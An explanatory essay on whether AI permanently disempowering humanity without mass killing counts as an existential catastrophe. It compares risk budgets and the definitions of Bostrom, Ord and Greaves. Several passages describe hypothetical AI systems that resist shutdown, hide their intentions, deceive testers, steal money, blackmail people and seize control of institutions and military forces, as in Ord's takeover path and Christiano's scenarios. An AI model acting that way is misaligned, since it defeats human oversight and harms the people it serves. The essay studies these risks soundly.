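# Permanent human disempowerment by AI without mass killing: whether it is an existential catastrophe and how to count it

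## The argument that AI can destroy only through existing weapons, and the reply to it

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential or future value, by extinction or otherwise. Researchers usually sort existential risks, the risks of such events, by cause, and many of their lists include nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. Some critics argue that AI doesn't deserve a separate entry because it could destroy humanity only with nuclear weapons, pathogens or something similar, which the lists already cover. One reply is that AI systems could take permanent control of resources, institutions and the future while most people stay alive.

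The dispute has practical consequences for risk budgets, which are tables that divide total existential risk among causes. The philosopher Toby Ord published a much-cited one in *The Precipice* (2020), giving his own estimate of the chance that each cause brings about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
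| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human making | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The table leaves out natural hazards such as asteroids, which Ord thought very unlikely to destroy humanity in any given century. The row for other human-made risks includes nanotechnology, hostile aliens and dystopias, the last of which matter for what follows.

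Ord meant his figures to show the right order of magnitude, and he thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even that surprisingly precise for such a subject. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that climate risk had gone down and nuclear risk up, and that for pandemics and AI there had been many changes with no clear direction. He gave no new numbers. The table is best read as an example of a risk budget, based on one careful person's guesses in 2020.

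People use such figures to make decisions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compared AI risk with the other rows to assess whether delaying superintelligent AI would make humanity safer. It estimated that a one-year delay would cut AI risk by about 1 per cent and add only 0.0001 per cent of natural risk, and including nuclear war and climate change did not change its conclusion that delay would be safer. That argument for delay depends on the AI row.

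The AI row also dominates the total. Without it, the other rows add up to about 9 per cent, or 1 in 11. A critic who thinks AI matters only as an aid to other dangers would move some of its risk to those rows. But doubling the figure for engineered pandemics and multiplying the one for nuclear war by ten would bring the sum to only about 13 per cent, and nearly all the money and effort would then go to biosecurity and arms control.

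### The weapons objection

The critics' argument, the weapons objection, runs in four steps:

1. An existential catastrophe means mass death, on a scale that ends humanity or comes close to it.
2. Killing on that scale takes a physical means. Software alone kills nobody.
3. The available means, chiefly nuclear weapons, pathogens and a ruined climate, already have rows in the budget.
4. AI therefore makes those rows bigger and has no row of its own.

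An estimate that counts AI risk only in this way, through means of mass killing, is a weapon-based estimate.

Few authors state the argument in full, but something like it shapes several official and semi-official assessments. The research institute RAND (2024) assessed six threats for the US government and concluded that AI differed from the other five because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". In its view, AI amplifies other risks. RAND's summary of the worst that AI could do begins with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* lists the military use of AI beside weapons of mass destruction. In the report's AI chapter, *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) identifies the integration of AI into nuclear command systems as the most serious long-term risk. A later RAND project, which one of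 its scientists described in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, examined whether AI could cause complete human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and did not count lesser outcomes.

The objection is most persuasive when AI has no hostile aims and simply makes dangerous technology arrive sooner and reach more people. It looks silly if one imagines an AI system with direct control of nuclear weapons, but RAND thought an accident of that sort the least likely of the nuclear scenarios it considered. It thought it more likely that a decision-support system would wrongly report an incoming strike to a human commander, who would then order retaliation.

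AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a wiki page from 2024, sets out several versions of this idea. One is that if AI speeds up research in general, it also speeds up the development of engineered plagues and weapons nobody has thought of yet, which leaves humanity less time to prepare for them. Another is that some technology might let a small group destroy a great deal without giving anyone else the means of defence, and AI might be such a technology or might produce one. A third version, which I find the least obvious, concerns labour.

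Large projects have always needed many people, so most people's refusal to work on a genocide has been a real protection. If AI systems can do the work instead, a project to kill everyone needs only a handful of backers.

Some evidence supports this. RAND recounts a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a generative model meant for drug discovery, rewarded it for toxicity, and obtained new candidate molecules for chemical weapons. In his 2024 talk, Ord worried that language models would increase the number of people able to make a catastrophic pathogen. He discussed this under pandemics, which is consistent with the weapons objection. The size of the effect is much less clear. AI Impacts notes that extra cognitive labour should speed up defences as well, and RAND stressed in 2024 that synthesising a molecule requires much more than designing it.

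The objectors have a good point about double-counting. If a terrorist group uses AI to build a pathogen, the resulting risk can be listed under pandemics or under AI, but a risk budget that lists it in full under both has counted it twice.

But the objectors' conclusion does not follow from amplification alone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing AI can magnify other dangers. They borrow Ord's term "risk factor" for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one. The standard example is a war between great powers. They also accept, without contradiction, that misaligned AI may be a danger in its own right. To leave AI with no row at all, the objectors have to show that it cannot cause an existential catastrophe in any other way, and for that they rely on the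 premise that such a catastrophe means mass death.

### The reply

Two other objections to the argument are fair, but both still concern killing. An AI system might develop a weapon that the budget doesn't list yet. And if the budget sorted catastrophes by who starts them instead of by what kills people, a plague released by an AI system would belong under AI. The reply that concerns disempowerment denies the argument's first step, on the grounds that an existential catastrophe need not involve mass death. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book, *The Precipice*, suggests that dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other risks.

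The reply usually starts from misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals differ from what its makers and users intended. This requires no malice. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from Ord's book, explains how it could happen. Developers train a system by rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest, but human values are too complicated to write down as a rule for giving rewards, and nobody knows how to infer them fully from what people do, so the system learns a flawed version of them. Some developers may aim only for profit or victory in war instead. Whatever its exact goal, a capable enough system then has reasons to resist its makers, since being switched off would hinder that goal and having more resources would help. It also has a reason to hide its intentions until people can no longer stop it.

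AI takeover happens if such systems succeed in actively gaining decisive power over civilisation against human wishes. Ord sketches one path, in which a system copies itself across the internet, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to do what it cannot do itself. His options for the last step to decisive power include getting human followers to use weapons of mass destruction and manipulating the leaders of major powers. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won control through words that moved other people to fight for them, so an AI system would not need robots. The comparison is slightly awkward for the reply, because all three men also killed on an enormous scale. It supports the claim that control can begin with persuasion, but leaves open whether control can be completed without mass killing.

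Disempowerment is people's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. It could result from a takeover, but it could also happen without a seizure of power. In gradual disempowerment, firms and governments steadily replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, until human wishes no longer count for much. Non-lethal disempowerment is permanent disempowerment, by either path, in which most people are not killed.

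Suppose that, without a nuclear war or a plague, AI systems have come to run the firms, the ministries and the media, and nobody can ever change the goals those systems pursue. Everyone has enough to eat. Elections still replace ministers, but the ministries carry on as before. If customers boycott a firm, it sells to other AI-run firms and keeps to its plans. If workers strike, nothing stops, because nothing depends on their work.

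An estimate based on a list of weapons gives this outcome no weight, however likely it is, because the outcome involves none of the means of killing on the list. RAND's assessment has a similar gap, even though its summary mentions human disempowerment and its AI chapter has a section on takeover. In that section, RAND asks what a supercapable AI system beyond human control would have to do to count as a global catastrophic risk, and finds only philosophical thought exercises in answer. On the disempowerment view, taking permanent control could be enough. RAND even quotes a description of survival without power by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that once computers took control, "We would survive at their sufferance."

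RAND also saw no compelling evidence in 2024 that such a takeover could occur within thirty years, and the example does not remove that doubt. The doubt is about probability, so someone could share it and still list the outcome separately with a low estimate. A more recent RAND paper, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), does list loss of human control separately, alongside cyberattacks and bioweapon misuse.

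### What the reply has to show

The example of a world full of living, well-fed but disempowered people does not by itself refute the weapons objection. Opponents of the objection must also show that the accepted definitions of existential catastrophe include such a world. A definition that counts only deaths would exclude it, and one that uses a vague phrase such as "humanity's potential" might or might not include it.

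Defenders of the reply must also describe a believable way for AI systems to gain control without mass killing. If AI systems could gain control only by first killing most of humanity, the objectors could still attribute the catastrophe to existing weapons. Defenders must then show that the loss would be permanent. This requires lock-in, meaning that a state of affairs, such as who holds power, becomes practically impossible to reverse. A bad century from which people recover is a different kind of disaster. Finally, because people in the example keep their lives and perhaps a good deal of comfort, defenders must explain what those people have lost and why it amounts to most of the value of the future.

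Finally, the risk budget may already include non-lethal disempowerment. Ord wrote that he had focused on an AI system "seizing control of the future", so his 1 in 10 estimate was not based on weapons. He also mentioned a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, but MichaelA could not tell whether the 1 in 10 included it. The budget counts dystopias in its row for other risks. Adding a separate row for non-lethal disempowerment may therefore count the same futures twice, which is the mistake at issue in the weapons objection.

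## Specifying the outcome and checking it against the definitions

"Disempowerment" can refer to several losses, which don't always occur together. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Domination is illegitimate power over people, and power over people is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. The definition includes "illegitimate" because much power over people is harmless. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and decides who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the team.

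Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good life. People are incapacitated when they can no longer find food and shelter, form friendships or do anything they consider meaningful, no matter who or what caused the loss.

Disenfranchisement is disempowerment in the sense used so far, the loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Bales applies the term to humanity as a species, so rule by a human world dictator would not count, because one human would still have a say even though most people would not.

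The reply to the weapons objection depends mainly on disenfranchisement. Existential catastrophes concern where civilisation ends up over the very long run, and disenfranchisement is the loss of any say in that. Domination, by contrast, is common in history, and many peoples have escaped it. Incapacitating most of humanity would cause enough hunger and homelessness to kill enormous numbers of people, so it would involve the mass death that the objectors have in mind.

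Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation. In the running example of AI-run firms and ministries, people have no say but still eat well and see their friends. Bales gives reasons to think this combination isn't contrived. An AI system that wants human labour could simply pay for it, and it might protect itself just by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. In his most extreme case, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People run their own planet but have no say in almost everything else that happens. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons destructive enough to deter conquest.

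Bales isn't sure that the galactic case should be called disempowerment, since the people in it still run a flourishing civilisation. He thinks the word fits better the more undesirable the situation is. So calling a situation disempowerment is already partly a moral judgement, and it's safer to describe the situation before choosing the word.

### What the description has to state

A usable description has to state who loses influence, what influence they lose, to whom, for how long, and whether they agreed to it.

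In the running example everyone loses influence, including the ministers and the owners of the firms. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) likewise examines an argument that includes the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity. If a small group used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, most people might be just as powerless, but that would be a different outcome with different causes. It may also belong in a different row of a risk budget, since Ord's table puts dystopias under other human-made risks. If a forecaster gives a probability of "disempowerment" without saying whose, readers can't tell which row it belongs in.

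It is harder to specify what influence people must lose. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a sensible standard. People need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI systems, but they don't have to supervise every action or understand every part of the machinery. The elections in the running example fail this test because they change nothing that the ministries do. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence by a number between 0 and 1, but they warn that the scale is uncalibrated and doesn't show how influence is divided among people. A claim that humanity will have lost 80 per cent of its influence by some date therefore has no clear meaning yet. It would be better to name particular decisions that people could no longer make, such as replacing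 the systems that run the army or the power grid.

AI systems can become more powerful without people losing out. Bales points out that a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and powerful while everyone else gains from better health. People can also lose influence without anyone else gaining it. Bales mentions that AI could make the world too complex for people to understand or shape. Gradual disempowerment may well look like this, with each firm and agency pursuing its own targets and no single system in charge. A trickier case is one where AI systems shape what people want, and people then freely make the decisions that the systems favour. Bales doesn't count that as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

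The outcome is permanent by stipulation. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the amount of influence people have at a given time from the chance that they will keep it or get it back. An occupied country may have almost no influence over its own affairs and still have an excellent chance of liberation. Evidence that people have handed a great deal of influence to AI is therefore not enough to show that they can't take it back.

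Carlsmith limits his concern to disempowerment without consent, which AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them. He doesn't assume that humans should always keep power, and he thinks that sharing it with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may be right. But he wants people to choose this on purpose, "with full knowledge of what we were doing and why".

Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify as either consent or a seizure of power. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, while the decisions together weaken the institutions through which people could change course. Nobody imposes the result, so it isn't a seizure of power, but nobody chooses it either, so it doesn't meet Carlsmith's standard of consent, which requires full knowledge.

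In the outcome specified here, all of humanity, including its rulers, permanently loses the ability to change what AI systems do with civilisation's main resources and institutions. People did not knowingly choose this, and most of them stay alive and reasonably comfortable.

### Bostrom's two definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its best-known definitions. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) applies the term to risks that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If people survive disempowerment, only the second part of this definition could apply.

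Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global, and it can be endurable or terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom used "terminal" for death and also for irreversible damage that radically reduces people's ability to live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples include a life sentence in prison for one person and permanent enslavement for a whole people, so the idea covered survival under someone else's permanent control from the start. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

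He then divided existential disasters into four groups. In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into a posthuman civilisation, meaning one whose members far exceed present human capacities. In a shriek, such a civilisation arises but realises only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, it arises and then gradually loses the things people value.

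Badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in this scheme. It is a bang if its goals lead it to annihilate humankind, and a shriek if it takes over and carries out the faulty goals that people gave it. A repressive world government is also a shriek. Only the AI bang requires a means of killing, so someone who counts only AI risks that involve weapons leaves out the AI shriek, which has been on the list since 2002.

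In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) kept the core of the definition and rewrote the classes. The new classes depend on technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it.
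- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches it, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

If the AI systems in the running example had no use for new technology and froze it at its present level, the result would be permanent stagnation. It seems more likely that capable systems would keep developing technology for their own purposes, in which case the class to check is flawed realization. In its definition, "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw later, and "dismally" means that the future realises only a small part of the value it could have had. Permanent disempowerment meets the first condition more or less by definition. Whether it meets the second depends on what the AI systems do with the world, and Bostrom acknowledges that deciding this requires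 a value judgement.

Bostrom's 2013 paper leaves it unclear whether an outcome with comfortable survivors can count as an existential catastrophe. He again plots risks on a grid, and existential risks sit where the harm is "crushing", which he explains as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The people in the running example are alive and their quality of life may be fine, so a strict reading of the grid would exclude their case. But Bostrom also says that flawed realization involves crushing harm, and his example is a future full of minds "far less happy than they could have been". He seems to be measuring quality of life against what could have existed, and on that reading the running example can qualify.

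Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He meant this to include, among others, descendants who have changed so much that they no longer belong to the species *Homo sapiens*. But AI systems built on Earth could also meet the description, and he allows that a civilisation of superintelligent machines could be technologically mature. In one of his examples of flawed realization, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, and the machines have no conscious experience. This is a catastrophe because nobody is left to enjoy the wealth. If the machines had rich and happy lives, the same replacement might not be a catastrophe under this definition, even though no humans remained.

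Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, turned this into an objection. In Torres's example, someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer. The mind copies itself and becomes superintelligent, and the copies destroy humanity and then flourish across the cosmos. Earth-originating intelligent life has neither died out nor lost its potential, so on Bostrom's 2002 definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction. It counts against the weapons objection because it shows that, on this definition, everyone could die without an existential catastrophe, and one could happen while everyone lives. But it is also a problem for the reply, since it means that human loss of control doesn't qualify on its own.

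### Ord's definition and the meaning of "potential"

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which amounts to "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He lists a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is fixed in a terrible form with little or no value. To count as an existential catastrophe, non-lethal disempowerment would have to be an unrecoverable dystopia.

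A comfortable population doesn't look much like a dystopia. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a Convergence Analysis post that compares Ord's definition with Bostrom's, collects several remarks by Ord that help with this case. He draws a comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at the time, but a catastrophic outcome for the child may already be fixed. He thinks that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, locking in the present state would count as an existential catastrophe. He also allows for dystopias that people want, such as a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

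That last case shows that an outcome can be an existential catastrophe even if people consented to it. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which a reliable genie offers humanity any future it likes and humanity unwisely picks a dismal one that looked best at the time. Neither definition makes an exception for futures that people chose. Carlsmith's restriction sets out which cases he wants to discuss. Whether an outcome meets that restriction may affect how bad it is, but an outcome that doesn't meet it can still be an existential catastrophe.

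Ord left the threshold vague. He requires that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone and very little remain, though there may still be a remote chance of recovery. Losing half wouldn't be enough, and Convergence Analysis would class that separately as a lasting but non-existential change of course. The loss can also be gradual. In his estimates for the next hundred years, Ord dates a catastrophe with delayed effects by its point of no return. Gradual disempowerment would therefore count in the year it became irreversible, which might be long before anyone noticed.

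He also left open how possible futures add up to "potential", which matters a lot for disempowerment. One reading is that potential equals the value of the best future still open to humanity. Carlsmith objects that a very good future remains open to an AI system in control of the world, in the sense that the system could bring it about if it wanted to. He compares this to his being able to jump out of a window, though he won't. On the best-future reading, AI systems that could hand power back but never do would not have destroyed any of humanity's potential.

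### Greaves's survey

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) examines four ways of defining the term: by extinction, by value actually lost, by expected value lost, and by potential lost.

The simplest extinction definition, the end of the human species, is too broad because it includes humanity's inevitable eventual extinction and its possible evolution into a worthy successor species. Greaves narrows it to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She considers this concept useful but too narrow, since people who study existential risk worry just as much about similarly bad futures in which somebody survives, such as one where a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

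To cover such cases, one can define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as the difference in value between the actual future and one in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. A practical drawback of this definition is that if AI systems took control tomorrow, nobody could be certain whether an existential catastrophe had occurred, because that would depend on how the next million years went.

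The definition by expected value avoids the wait. It uses the value of each possible future weighted by its probability, given the evidence available. In simplified notation, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(event) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

Here E(before) is the expected value of the future before the event, E(event) is the expected value if the event happens, and E(extinction) is the expected value if humanity immediately goes extinct. α stands for whatever counts as a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent, and thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

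Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth 0 and the future before a takeover is worth 100. If the takeover leaves a 1 per cent chance of recovering a future worth 100, and the future is otherwise worth 2, the expected value after the takeover is about 3. The loss is 97, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If the chance of recovery were 60 per cent, the expected value would be about 61 and the loss 39, so the takeover wouldn't be an existential catastrophe.

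The 1 per cent figure comes from a case that Greaves calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a global dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out but has a small chance of falling. She uses it against the best-future reading of "potential". The best future is still possible in that case, so on that reading humanity has lost no potential, which is plainly wrong. On another reading, potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. Greaves objects that many of these scenarios are alarming because nobody expects humanity to follow that policy. She concludes that "potential" makes sense only if it means much the same as "expected value", and that it would be less confusing to use the latter term.

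In *Secret lock-in*, another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over with the help of powerful AI, and only its inner circle knows that nobody can ever overthrow it. Years later the public might find out. The discovery would sharply lower anyone's estimate of how good the future will be, so a careless formula would count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore evaluates an event by what it would bring about instead of what it would be evidence for, using an operation from decision theory called counterfactual imaging. Likewise, if the AI systems in the running example gained control quietly, a leaked report proving that nobody can change their goals would be evidence of a catastrophe that had already happened.

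Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. Without that condition, brief suffering among an enormous number of people could qualify, even if everything returned to normal afterwards.

### Three versions of the running example

The definitions lead to different answers when the example is made more specific. In one version, the AI systems use nearly all available resources for purposes with no value, perhaps endless factories that serve nobody, while people live on in comfort. In another, the systems build a flourishing civilisation alongside the powerless humans. In a third, people regain control after 200 years and find their long-term prospects undamaged. The table shows whether the original loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe under each definition.

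| Definition | AIs create nothing of value | AIs build a flourishing civilisation | People regain control after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes, a shriek | No, if it achieves much of what is possible and desirable | No, humanity recovers |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Yes, a flawed realization | No, on the same condition | No, the flaw had a remedy |
| Ord, 2020 | Yes, an unrecoverable dystopia | No, if the AIs are moral agents who achieve much of value | Only if recovery had been a remote chance |
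| Value lost in fact | Yes | No, if the AIs' lives are valuable enough | No |
| Expected value lost | Yes, unless a good outcome had looked likely | Yes, if a worthless future had looked far more likely | Yes, if recovery had looked very unlikely |

The "yes" answers for the worthless version assume that the survivors' own lives make up a small part of what the future could have held. Bostrom's figures support this, if one accepts their scale. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to about 10¹⁸ years of human life, while his lower bound for biological human life across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years. People who kept the Earth and lost everything else would have about one part in 10¹⁶ of that total. But someone who expects civilisation never to leave Earth can't use this argument. If billions of comfortable people go on living here for as long as they otherwise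 would have, most of the value may survive, unless control over their future is itself a large part of its value.

The flourishing version is a bigger problem for the reply. Humans lose as much influence as in the worthless version, but under most of the definitions this version no longer counts as an existential catastrophe. Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans create, and Greaves says explicitly that replacement by another intelligent and sentient species need not be a catastrophe. People disagree about whether misaligned AI systems would produce anything worth having. The table does show that "AI takes permanent control" isn't a complete description of an existential catastrophe, because it leaves out what the AI systems then do.

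Some readers will take this as a fault in the definitions. Torres proposed defining the victims as the present population or any future population that we care about. That deals with the extremist uploads, because nobody wants them to kill our descendants. It is less clear how the change applies to comfortable survivors, because Torres still requires the harm to be death or a lasting reduction in quality of life. One would have to argue that losing control is such a reduction, even for people who have everything else.

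In the version where people recover, whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on when one judges it. A historian looking back after 200 years would say that little was lost, and Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief" on the scale that concerns him. (Torres finds it odd that a civilisation could be crippled for a billion years without this counting as an existential catastrophe, provided it later recovered.) A forecaster at the moment of takeover might reasonably have put the chance of recovery at 1 per cent and called the takeover an existential catastrophe. Greaves describes such a history as an existential catastrophe, the takeover, followed by an existential eucatastrophe, the unexpected recovery. Ord and a colleague coined the latter term for an event that raises the expected value of the future about as much as an existential catastrophe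 lowers it.

An estimate's meaning depends on whether it covers all takeovers that look permanent or only those that turn out to be. An estimate of the second kind can't be larger if every takeover that lasts also looks permanent from the start, and it could be much smaller if people often recover from takeovers that looked permanent.

### The complaint that "existential" is being stretched

One might object that all this shows only that philosophers use "existential" too broadly, since the word should have something to do with existence and the people in the running example exist.

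The complaint that "existential risk" has been stretched matches common usage but gets the term's history backwards. Convergence Analysis believes that Bostrom introduced the term in this field in 2002, and his definition already covered survivors whose potential is gone. Torres found in 2015 that writers more often used it for the death of the species than for Bostrom's broader idea, and quoted the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example. Convergence Analysis noticed the same habit and recommended saying "extinction" when that is what one means.

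Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word, but she answers that it is at most a reason to rename the broader concept, which would still need a definition. She also defends the existing name on the grounds that the broader concept does concern the existence of something, a flourishing future for humanity. That defence is a bit strained, but the first answer is enough, because a change of name wouldn't change how likely the outcome is or how much would be lost in it.

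As a category, extinction has one advantage: people can agree on whether it has happened without agreeing on what makes a future valuable. Among the definitions Greaves surveys, it is the only kind in use that contains no value judgement. An assessor working for a government may prefer it for that reason, and the RAND project on complete human extinction was legitimate on those terms. It would be a mistake, though, to treat its result and Ord's 1 in 10 as rival answers to one question, because Ord's estimate is of something broader.

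Greaves suggests a way to keep most of that advantage without leaving out the survivors. Researchers can use the evaluative concept of existential catastrophe to choose which events to study, including AI lock-in, and then analyse each event in more neutral terms. A forecaster would estimate the chance that all of humanity permanently loses the ability to redirect the AI systems that run its institutions, with most people still alive. A separate estimate would cover how much of the future's value would be lost as a result, so two people could agree on the probability but disagree about the lost value.

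## Tracing economic and political routes to control

To estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses control while most people survive, a forecaster needs to know how AI systems could gain control without mass killing. The two main routes are deliberate power-seeking by AI systems and gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence even though no system tries to take it.

The two routes call for different remedies. If every AI system had the goals its makers intended, none would seek power against their wishes. But the drift could continue, because systems that each did what their owners asked could together produce a result nobody wanted.

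### AI systems that seek power

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gave an early account of both routes. He thought they were more realistic than the usual picture of a malicious system that surprises its creators.

Christiano's account of power-seeking starts with training, which tries out an enormous number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, just like one that simply does its job, because good work is how it gets more responsibility. Testing for good behaviour doesn't help much if the influence-seeking system knows what the testers are looking for. Christiano admitted that he didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He was somewhat reassured that training changes a system in small steps, so developers might get one that behaves roughly as intended before any system is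 sophisticated enough to gain from scheming. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

At first, such a system would gain influence mostly by being useful. Suppose a shipping company lets one choose its suppliers. The system saves money, so the directors let it negotiate contracts, then set prices, then decide whom to hire. Some of the people it hires do physical work that it can't do, and to them it's an ordinary employer. The transport ministry starts asking for its advice, and the advice is good. Meanwhile the company's planners retire, and young people see no point in learning the trade. Ten years later the directors can still vote to switch the system off, but no human knows how to run the fleet, and rivals that kept their systems would take the company's customers.

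Christiano described the same problem on a much larger scale on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to remove it. Nearly all the "people" doing anything in the world would be AI systems, and they would oppose going back.

The main version of Christiano's 2019 scenario ends violently. People become so dependent on automation that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Systems that had behaved well to keep people's trust then have less reason to do so, and a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures that causes a great deal of obvious destruction. An estimate that counts only deaths from known weapons might capture some of this harm.

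But Christiano also describes a version without any overt catastrophe. Military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same forces. He suggests that similar "bloodless revolutions" could happen if influence-seeking systems worked within the law, or by deception.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in a comment under the post that wording like this wrongly suggests that no robot armies are involved. He pointed out that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems would hold military force that humanity couldn't overcome. His correction is fair, and it gives the weapons objection some support, because control may rest on a threat of force even if nobody carries it out. Still, an army that ignores its orders and stays in its barracks kills nobody, so an estimate based on death tolls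 would miss the takeover.

### Drift without a power-seeker

Christiano's other scenario can happen without influence-seeking AI. Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure, and these often differ slightly from what people want. Police can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and AI would help them find many more ways to do either. For a while, people notice the problem and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to do this, and they delegate the choice of measures as well. There is no clear moment when things go wrong, partly because most people really are getting richer.

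In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation of how this could happen. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people put pressure on them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. They think people underrate the second reason because it has always been true.

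Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what firms make. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI systems do the same work for less, firms that keep their human staff will lose business to firms that don't. AI systems can also work around the clock, and employers can copy a good one for the cost of the computing power, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. As less money goes to wages, firms have less reason to make what people want.

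Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and much voluntary obedience. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need was a major reason states gave their subjects more say. Even a dictator needs human guards, who may refuse to shoot or stand aside during a coup. AI could remove these needs one by one, as taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages and automated police and soldiers replace people who might disobey. The paper's closest existing comparison is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens.

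The paper's argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, an ideology like that could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people.

The most original part of the paper explains why the economy, the state and culture may fail to correct one another. Suppose people lose their wages and the government taxes AI firms to pay everyone an income. This relieves poverty, but citizens now depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their taxes, so they lose a source of influence over it when they most need one. Similarly, if the state tries to protect people from AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what they hear about the state. Giving voters more direct power over the government would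 reduce that danger, but would also make the government more vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion.

The evidence for this part is thin. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence politics and public attitudes. This example shows that influence can spread from one institution to another. But many governments eventually restricted tobacco, so it also shows a successful, though very late, correction.

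*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop inside government. Public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions effectively, and without that challenge the arrangement becomes entrenched, even though everyone can still vote. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that no central authority could decide to keep control on humanity's behalf, and that humanity's resilience has come from having many separate parts that fail for different reasons.

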